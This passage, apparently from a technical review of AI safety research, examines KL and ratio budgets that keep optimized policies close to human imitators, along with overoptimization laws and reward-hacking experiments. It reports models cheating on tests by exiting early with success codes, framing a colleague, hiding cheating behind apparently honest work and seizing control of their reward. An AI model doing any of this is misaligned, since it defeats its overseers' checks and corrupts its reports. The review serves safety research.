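where each word stands for the probability of the act. A ratio cap measured from the imitator limits only the first factor on the right. Suppose people take some act once in a billion tasks and the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000. The second factor is then 100,000. A cap of 10 lets the improved policy take the act once in 1,000 tasks, which is a million times as often as people do.

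The same error matters less for a KL budget, but only because the budget was already loose. With a budget of 0.1 nats per task, the error raises the highest rate the policy could reach from 0.68% of tasks to 2.3%.

An imitator can also give an act too little probability. If people do something once in 1,000 tasks and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, a cap of 10 limits the policy to a hundredth of the human rate. This is harmless for most acts, but not for precautions such as stopping to call a supervisor.

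### Errors that training barely corrects

Taking logs and averaging over the improved policy's behavior gives

KL(policy || people) = KL(policy || imitator) + average of ln(imitator / people)

The last term is the imitator's error on what the improved policy does. Training an imitator reduces a different quantity, KL(people || imitator), which averages over what people do. In the example, the overrated act adds only 0.0001 nats per task to that quantity, or a hundred-millionth of a nat per token. An imitator can therefore predict human transcripts extremely well and still be 100,000 times too likely to take the act.

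In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose people never delete records, while the imitator and the improved policy both delete them in 0.5% of tasks. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero and the people's divergence from the imitator is 0.005 nats, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

### Why even an ideal imitator leaves room for inhuman acts

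To find out whether a better imitator would solve the problem, Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal one. It treats every computer program that could generate behavior as a hypothesis about the people it imitates. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The imitator raises the weights of programs that predict the transcripts well, then averages all the programs' predictions by weight. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, a formal ideal of prediction that no computer can run exactly.

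Suppose the office switches to a records system that no clerk has used. One program amounts to "act like a clerk", and another to "act like a clerk until the new system arrives, then do whatever scores highest". Both give the same probabilities to everything in the transcripts, so no number of transcripts can change their relative weights. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth of the first one's.

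The paper's main theorem generalizes this example:

1. Take any event that has never happened before, and a policy that earns a nearly maximal score once it does.
2. For every program in the imitator's set, construct a variant that behaves identically until the event and follows the high-scoring policy afterwards.
3. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the score, the event and a number that sets how high a score to aim for, plus a small constant for the search procedure.
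4. When the event arrives, each variant still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original, so the variants together hold at least that share of the total.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of acts at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The divergence between them is at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

This limit covers everything the policy does after the event, and it holds no matter how safe the people were. If Δ is 100 bits, the divergence is at most 69 nats. Over 1,000 tasks of 10,000 tokens each, that is an average of at most 0.000007 nats per token. The policy can copy the imitator until the event happens, which leaves its whole budget for afterwards.

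More training data hardly helps. Events that have already happened no longer count as new, but other simple events still do, such as the arrival of time step one billion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation would make matters worse. Under a limit on total variation, optimization raises the probability of only the highest-scoring actions, even if the reference imitates humans perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference.

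The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy lies near the imitator, but whether that policy is dangerous depends on the score. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the highest reward only by taking control of the reward from its developers.

### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, as the imitator. The improved policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

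An ordinary penalty per token did not work well. Once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. The researchers instead built a strict limit into the policy's network, which set how much of the conversation's remaining budget to use on the next token. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats per conversation and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned much less than the others.

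The policy learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns leave room for many more replies. With an allowance of 20 nats, the policy used a large share on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the policy could not force the conversation into silence, but it used nearly its whole allowance on the attempt and had moderate success. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

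An imitator would produce a behavior 10 nats away from it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers repeatedly meet remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one conversation in 22,000. They conclude that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from human behavior, though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. They did not measure how often human teachers behave this way, but their guess is hard to dispute.

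The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty lines stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch to silence. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

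### From the ideal imitator to trained networks

The experiment tests only part of the theorem. Mixtral is not a weighted average of programs. The theorem also relies on high-scoring policies being simple to describe, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high score. Finally, the experiment produced rude behavior rather than a catastrophe.

Several of the theorem's assumptions carry over to neural networks. Networks learn by reducing the same divergence, KL(people || imitator), so training corrects their errors on rare acts just as weakly. A language model's final layer normally gives every token a positive probability, however small. New situations also keep arising. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

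It is less clear that a network assigns some probability to every simple alternative. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared training a network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. Such a network might assign an inhuman act much less probability than the ideal imitator would, or much more if its one hypothesis is wrong about the new situation.

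The theorem also assumes an unlimited search for the high-scoring policy, whereas ordinary training reinforces only the behaviors it samples. A behavior 10 nats away turns up often enough for training to reinforce it, but one 69 nats away turns up only about once in 10³⁰ samples, so training could reach it only through intermediate behaviors that each raise the score.

All of this concerns optimization against an imitator, and imitation alone may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of people would pose a risk of human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

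### An imitator that underestimates

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a *pessimistic* imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. Suppose two hypotheses about the clerks have equal weight:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
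| archive | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| merge | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| delete | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| ask for help | | | | 0.10 |

If the first hypothesis is right, clerks never delete a record in this situation. Capping the improved policy's probability of deletion at 10 times the average across hypotheses would still allow it to delete the record half the time, while capping it at 10 times the minimum would never allow deletion.

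As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the minimum can't exceed the human probability. Any policy within a given number of nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least that close to the humans. A cap on the ratio also carries over. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The remedy has several drawbacks. Someone has to be available to answer the agent's questions. If the hypotheses disagree widely, no policy stays close to the minimum, and the agent must constantly stop and ask. A policy that stays this close to people also gives up some superhuman performance. The largest problem is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation, so the paper doesn't test the remedy experimentally. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the leading hypotheses, but Cohen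 and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same plausible hypothesis.

### What the deferring imitator guarantees

Cohen and colleagues introduced the pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where they analyzed it without any reward to optimize. It starts out ignorant, works in an environment that never resets, and learns from the demonstrator's answers. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable hypotheses. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious.

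The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the hypotheses. It also assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever took it. Let w be the true policy's initial weight and |A| the number of possible actions, and define

s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The paper proves three main results:

- The true policy stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
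- If we cube the probability of asking for help at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most s. Requests can continue forever, but they must become rarer.
- Suppose an event has probability p over the first t steps with the demonstrator in charge. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true policy stays among the leading hypotheses is at most

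t²s / (L − 3 · ln ln(1 + e^(L/3)))³, where L = ln(t²s / 27p)

Adding α/w to this bound covers the case in which the true policy drops out of the leading set. The bound approaches zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator has no such guarantee in new situations.

The bound is very weak, however, because it falls only with the cube of a logarithm. Even in a generous case with two possible actions, ten steps, w at 0.5 and α at 0.05, it drops below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻¹⁹⁹, and α/w adds another 10%. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on a deletion that people make once in a million tasks. It is most useful for acts that the demonstrator would never take, because the imitator also never takes them while the true policy stays among the leading hypotheses.

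The imitator did far better in a simulation, where it learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million hypotheses about the employee it was imitating. A client would quit once the record of recommendations fitted some other set of tastes more than 100 times as well as the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the clients' requests. The test was favorable because the hypotheses included the true policy by design.

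The dispute under michaelcohen's post was mainly about w. Christiano worried about hypotheses that imitate people faithfully until they have a chance to do harm. If the true hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe than one of these, its weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller, and α has to be smaller still. michaelcohen answered that a treacherous program must work out the honest prediction and also decide when to depart from it, so the honest program should be shorter. Christiano replied that a short program can generate and run a longer one, so a program's parts are not always simpler than the whole.

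### Agreement among several models

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a related method that uses existing models. They start with k models and hope that at least s of them are safe (s is now a number of models). The program picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it stops and returns nothing.

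They proved that the combined system gives any kind of unsafe response at most R times as often as the s safest models do on average. Suppose three of five models delete records once in a million tasks. With s at 3 and R at 10, the combined system deletes them at most ten times in a million, even if the other two models always do. Nobody has to know which models are safe or list the unsafe responses in advance.

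The method often fails to return a response unless the models overlap. If each attempt has a 1% chance of acceptance, all ten attempts fail about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may overlap very little, and over a 10,000-token task small differences in style would make the overlap tiny. The method also can't correct an error that all the models share, and shared errors are likely if the models learned from the same transcripts.

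### The references that developers use

The fine-tuned model usually used as the reference may itself have moved away from human behavior. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions matched people's behavior. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. Over successive Qwen generations, the base models matched people more closely, but the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions widened.

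*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models gave longer and less varied responses than people. Further training on human responses brought both length and variety closer to those of human responses in all four evaluations. Prompting the models and training them to prefer human responses to their own helped less consistently. A developer who has human transcripts can therefore improve the reference by training it on them directly.

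*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world distributions and found that instruction-tuned models did as well as their base models or better in every family. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a model can encode how often people do something without doing it that often itself, and a reference has to do it at the human rate.

Base models have a different fault, which grows with the length of the text. If a model matched people perfectly, its average negative log-probability would be the same on its own text as on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the two averages for models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. For base models, the average was higher on their own text, and the gap widened as they wrote. The likely cause is that a model occasionally picks a rare token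 that it continues poorly, and the text then becomes less like human writing.

Larger models were hardly better on prose. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider typical of text, cutting the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Instruction tuning makes the text more coherent, as do sampling methods that exclude improbable tokens, but both lower the probability the model assigns to human text. An improved office agent may therefore be closest to its reference late in a task, when the reference is least like a person.

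Machine-written text in the training data adds another error, even if the imitator learns its data perfectly. Suppose people delete records in one task in a million, but 1% of the "human" transcripts come from an older agent that deletes records in 1% of its tasks. The combined data then has 101 deletions per million tasks. A cap set at ten times the rate of a perfect imitator of that data would allow 1,010 deletions per million tasks, about a thousand times the human rate. Cao and colleagues note that three of the four model families they studied have not published their training details, so outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the data from those of model size.

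Machine-written text can also contain too few rare words. *GRAFT* (2026) compared human text with 1,000 samples from each of three sizes of ELF, a language model that gradually turns noise into text. Common words appeared about as often as in human text, but the rarest were underrepresented, and increasing the model from 105 to 652 million parameters did not help. A standard summary of the word frequencies looked normal because common words dominate it. An imitator trained on such text would underestimate how often people do rare things.

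### Calibration on rare acts

Experiments in which people guess the next word provide the most direct check of an imitator's probabilities. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all matched the variety of human guesses poorly. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences with at least 100 human answers each. The best model it tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people had chosen. That model did reasonably well on words that nearly everyone chose and on words that about one person in 100 chose. Larger models matched people better, but all of those tested were small by current standards.

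With 100 answers per sentence, such data contain no information about choices that people make once in a million times. For rare words, the human sample may even be less accurate than the model. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) investigated why language models predict how much effort a word takes to read better than human guesses do. They found evidence that the guesses are too coarse and that the models assign accurate probabilities to uncommon words.

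Artificial languages avoid this problem because the researcher knows every true probability. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), networks trained on samples from such languages underestimated the probability of the languages' sequences, especially rare ones. Since probabilities sum to one and the common sequences had not gained the missing probability, it must largely have gone to sequences that the language produces extremely rarely or never. If imitators of people make the same error, they underestimate the probability of many rare human acts and overestimate the probability of inhuman ones, which optimization can then amplify.

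Such a mistake would barely affect standard error measures. If the true probability is one in a billion and the imitator's estimate is one in 10,000, the squared error is about 0.00000001. Parulekar and Liu designed a measure that depends mainly on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability. But using it requires knowing the true probability, and by the rule of three, confirming that people perform an act no more than once in a billion tasks would require about three billion recorded tasks in which nobody performed it.

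## Which measures predict that improvement has turned harmful

A developer can use a policy's distance from its reference to decide when to stop training if true value rises with distance up to some point and then falls, and if that point is roughly the same across runs. Researchers have plotted such curves in several experiments, nearly always with KL divergence from a fine-tuned model on one axis and average reward on the other.

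### Overoptimization curves

Human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage of optimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

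As optimization continued, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

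The two coefficients, α and β, roughly correspond to two kinds of error in the proxy. Gao and colleagues associate α with independent noise added to the true value. If the true value and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in proxy score is real. Such noise makes the gain smaller than it looks but never turns it into a loss. They associate the eventual fall, and therefore β, mainly with responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

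The paper plots the fitted coefficients but doesn't list their values, so the next table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 nats | 147 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
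| 16 nats | 24 million | 0 | 0.89 |

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β ln d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) = 4.5, or 20 nats. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

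### Why equal KL can mean unequal optimization

In the table, 16 nats is far too much for best-of-n and slightly too little for reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning likewise needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to ruin it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

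They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize. Some changes increase KL without affecting either reward, as Policy B's style does. Small, well-targeted changes can also alter behavior substantially while keeping KL low, as Policy A's deletions do. The proxy score was a better common scale. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher gold peak.

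KL divergence was more informative within a single method. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy, reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. The curve changed when the proxy was better. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

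Collecting fresh ratings during training should also help. If a developer retrains the reward model k times and the coefficients stay the same, the second formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. With the invented values, four rounds would add 1.24 at the old peak. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction without testing it, but it shows why a turning point measured with one reward model is a poor predictor of the turning point with the next.

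In these experiments, training with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao, the paper's first author, posted a summary as leogao, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, and guessed in the discussion under it that the extra steps needed to reach the same divergence with a penalty did "something weird". Gao was also less confident in this result than in the others because it depended on the training settings. The summary adds that the gold model leaves out any mismatch between people's ratings and what they really want, which may be most of the difficulty.

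### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference methods train the policy without a separate reward model, adjusting it until its own likelihood ratios account for people's choices between pairs of responses. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). IPO and SLiC use different loss functions. These methods might reduce overoptimization because the policy has no separate proxy to exploit.

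Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The share of comparisons that the model won followed the same pattern, rising and then falling as KL divergence increased. With loose limits on divergence, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

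Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The win rates also rose and then fell as an approximation to KL(reference || improved) increased. The training loss and the model's accuracy at predicting preferences had little relation to the win rate, so a developer watching only those figures could easily miss the decline.

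The turning point varied with the model and method. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest got little or no worse with IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to responses missing from the data. Suppose a dataset contains one vote for response 1 over response 2, one vote the other way, and no votes on response 3. If the reference gives 1 and 2 equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too, even if that policy almost always gives response 3. If response 3 is a deletion, training on these votes doesn't discourage it. In a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences of actions, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

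### How the turning point depends on data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move given the number of human comparisons behind its proxy. In their model, the true values of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy knows nothing about them. If the KL divergence is at most K nats, then for any positive t

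average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). This limit is one explanation for the square root in the earlier curves.

The comparisons impose a second limit because they give the policy no information about responses that were never compared. If there are M comparisons and a share p of the responses in them is relevant to any one prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Moving further than about ln(1 + 2pM) nats therefore can't raise the maximum gain. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, that distance is 7.6 nats, and ten times as many comparisons would increase it by only 2.3 nats.

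Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and found the highest gold score that each proxy could reach through best-of-n or exponential reweighting. This peak grew linearly with the square root of ln M. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless preferences and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M itself fit about as well.

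These fits describe the height of the peak, not its position, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. The theorem also limits the gain but doesn't predict when a flawed proxy will cause a loss. It assumes normally distributed values, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed rewards that make a small KL divergence most misleading.

### The highest-scoring responses

For best-of-n, the turning point depends on how good the responses with the very highest proxy scores really are. *Whether or Where?* (2026) defines Q(u) as the average true value of responses at quantile u of the proxy score, so that Q(0.99) describes those at the 99th percentile. If no two responses have the same score, the average true value under best-of-n is

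∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ Q(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The reward model affects the result only through Q. Rescaling its scores changes nothing as long as their order stays the same.

Suppose responses in the bottom 90% by proxy score succeed 50% of the time, and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles succeed 80% of the time. Responses in the top 1%, which exploit a loophole in the proxy, succeed only 20% of the time. A single draw then succeeds 52.4% of the time. Best-of-18 raises this to about 66%, but with 62 or more draws, the selected response succeeds less often than a single draw.

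Suppose a second proxy has no loophole, and its top 1% also succeeds 80% of the time, so best-of-62 succeeds 80% of the time. Both policies have a KL divergence of 3.1 nats and the same largest likelihood ratio, because those depend only on n. A measure of distance that ignores true value therefore cannot distinguish the harmful policy from the useful one. A developer can find this difference by checking a few hundred of the highest-scoring responses, which is much easier than searching for a rare event among all responses.

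Soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, can delay the decline. In a toy problem, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the method reduced the harm from over-selection at a well-chosen temperature while keeping a competitive trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### Correlated Proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether changing the measure of departure would better prevent harm. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation requirement excludes objectives that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Because the threshold is the base policy's true reward, a mediocre result counts as hacking only if the developer would have been better off not optimizing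 at all.

This definition is less demanding than earlier ones. One of them called a proxy "unhackable" only if it was equivalent to the true reward apart from scale, a condition that hardly any practical proxy could meet.

The lower bound on the true gain uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Developers can use its divergence term, √((1 − ρ²)χ²), as a penalty, subtracting it from the proxy reward measured in standard deviations. A proxy with a higher correlation ρ therefore needs a smaller penalty. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy's proxy gain will exceed its penalty.

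The experiments compare penalties in five settings. Two are the traffic and diabetes simulators described earlier. In the third, a pandemic simulator, a policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy reward leaves out the political backlash against them. In the fourth, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The fifth is a chatbot, with a large reward model providing the true reward and a smaller one providing the proxy. The table shows true reward, and higher is better in every setting.

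| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
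| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. Whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered most in the diabetes simulator, where penalties on action probabilities did not improve on the base policy, while both occupancy penalties reduced its losses by about a third.

The evidence for chi-squared over KL divergence is less consistent. Using chi-squared made a large difference for the tomatoes and small differences for traffic and diabetes. For the chatbot, its advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. In the pandemic simulator, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty that considered the situations visited and ignored actions.

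Each figure in the table is the median of five runs at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure true reward can't choose the weight this way, so it is more useful to know that the occupancy and chi-squared penalties also seemed to work over a wider range of weights. These experiments compare penalties, not policies at equal distances, so they don't establish a distance at which harm begins.

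### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues changed the penalty in direct preference training. Their method, χPO, alters one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the log of the likelihood ratio z, χPO uses

z + ln z

This expression comes from penalizing half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. At the best policy, a response's reward equals β times this expression plus a constant, so large ratios require very large rewards.

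Under a KL penalty, Policy A's bonus of 9.2β for a deletion makes deletions 10,000 times as likely, which raises them to 10,000 per million tasks. Under the combined penalty, the same bonus makes deletions only about 8.1 times as likely, or roughly eight per million tasks. Ordinary trajectories keep a ratio of almost exactly 1, so the ratio z for deletions must satisfy z + ln z = 1 + 9.2. Reaching Policy A's rate under this penalty would take a bonus of about 10,000β.

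Roughly, χPO guarantees that, with enough preference data, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose behavior the data cover well. The amount needed depends on how well the data cover that one comparison policy (*single-policy concentrability*), so the data don't have to cover everything the model might learn to do. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as the first practical, general-purpose method of this kind with provable protection against overoptimization.

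Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as primarily theoretical, and the guarantee is about average reward. It protects against a deletion that the learned reward wrongly favors by a moderate amount, but if the learned reward favors the deletion strongly enough, the combined penalty still permits it.

### What average reward leaves out

A policy can pass the peak of an overoptimization curve without becoming dangerous, for example if its answers only grow longer and less useful. It can also do rare, serious harm well before the peak, because a rare event barely changes an average. If a deletion lowers the gold score by five standard deviations, Policy A's deletions would reduce the average by 0.05, on a curve whose peak might be 1. With 1,000 sampled tasks, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.03.

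The gold model scores the agent's response, so if the final message politely reports success, the deleted records may not affect the score at all.

Gao and colleagues give an example of how much a single question can differ from the average. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which had the highest gold score of the three, 0.55. The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many questions, and the turning point of the average predicts little about any particular question.

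Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking has the same limitation. A version of Policy A could also file more accurately than people do, gaining 2 points per ordinary task but losing 100 points per deletion. Its average gain would be 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 points. Because it would earn more true reward than the base policy, it wouldn't count as hacking under this definition, even though it would destroy records 10,000 times as often. If the true reward subtracted 1,000 points per deletion instead, the same policy would count as hacking. The definition can therefore cover rare harms if the true reward gives them enough weight, but an experiment must still sample enough tasks to observe them.

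### Experiments that record hacking

Very few experiments measure both divergence and the frequency of harmful acts in the same policies. The closest are Reichherzer and colleagues' work on insecure code and Cohen and colleagues' silent-teacher experiment, but each covered only one kind of bad behavior.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) reports the most relevant test of KL penalties. The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems that contained three loopholes. One loophole let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. In the main comparison, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. Each model still learned to cheat with at least two of the three penalty weights tested (0, 0.005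 and 0.02). In separate runs, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat sooner when the weight was lower.

Golechha and colleagues also tested the trained models for misconduct on unrelated tasks, including whether they would frame a colleague. The 7-billion-parameter model did so in 18% of tests, both without a penalty and with a penalty weight of 0.02. The penalty may also have made cheating harder to notice. Models trained with it more often wrote out an apparently honest attempt at the problem and then cheated, although Golechha and colleagues ran too few comparisons to claim that the penalty caused this.

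They tracked KL divergence during training but report their cheating results by penalty weight. The weight doesn't determine how far a policy moves, so the results show that ordinary penalties can fail, but not the distance at which cheating began.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction in which training changes the model's parameters as a warning sign. On math problems, that direction changed substantially more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions found in clean runs delayed the hacking and preserved more of the model's ability. This measure requires a clean run for comparison, and it tracks a change inside the model that may not alter its behavior.

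In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) instead predict hacking from the frequency of the hacking itself. They collected 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. A high rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an early onset. Some models that rarely exploited the loophole at first quickly came to exploit it often, and the same starting model behaved very differently when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem.

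Their simulator, SimHack, keeps three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It repeats two steps:

1. Draw a batch of simulated answers from the current probabilities.
2. Raise or lower the probabilities according to what the batch contained, including the effect of answers to one problem on behavior in others.

The researchers fitted the second step to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the onset for the larger one under eight unseen training setups. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each setup. SimHack was also better at ranking the setups by risk. When the researchers used it to order the training problems, they could train 96.6% more before hacking became dominant.

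These are the strongest predictions of harmful change in any of the experiments, and they use no measure of distance from the reference. However, they require a detector for the particular hack and runs in which the hack happened. The 50% onset threshold is also far too high for rare harms, since an agent that deleted records in 1% of tasks would never reach it.

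## Choosing the metric and size of the improvement budget

A detector for one known hack can't replace an improvement budget, so a developer still has to choose how to measure a policy's departure from human behavior. A good measure can be estimated from a practical number of samples, doesn't penalize harmless changes, and is hard to game during training. A budget based on it should limit rare harm while allowing useful improvement.

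The table applies the main candidates to the three office agents.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions per million tasks (people: 1) | 10,000 | 1 | 0 to 10 |
| KL divergence per token, in nats | 0.000008 | 0.01 | 0.00023 |
| KL divergence per task, in nats | 0.082 | 100 | 2.3 |
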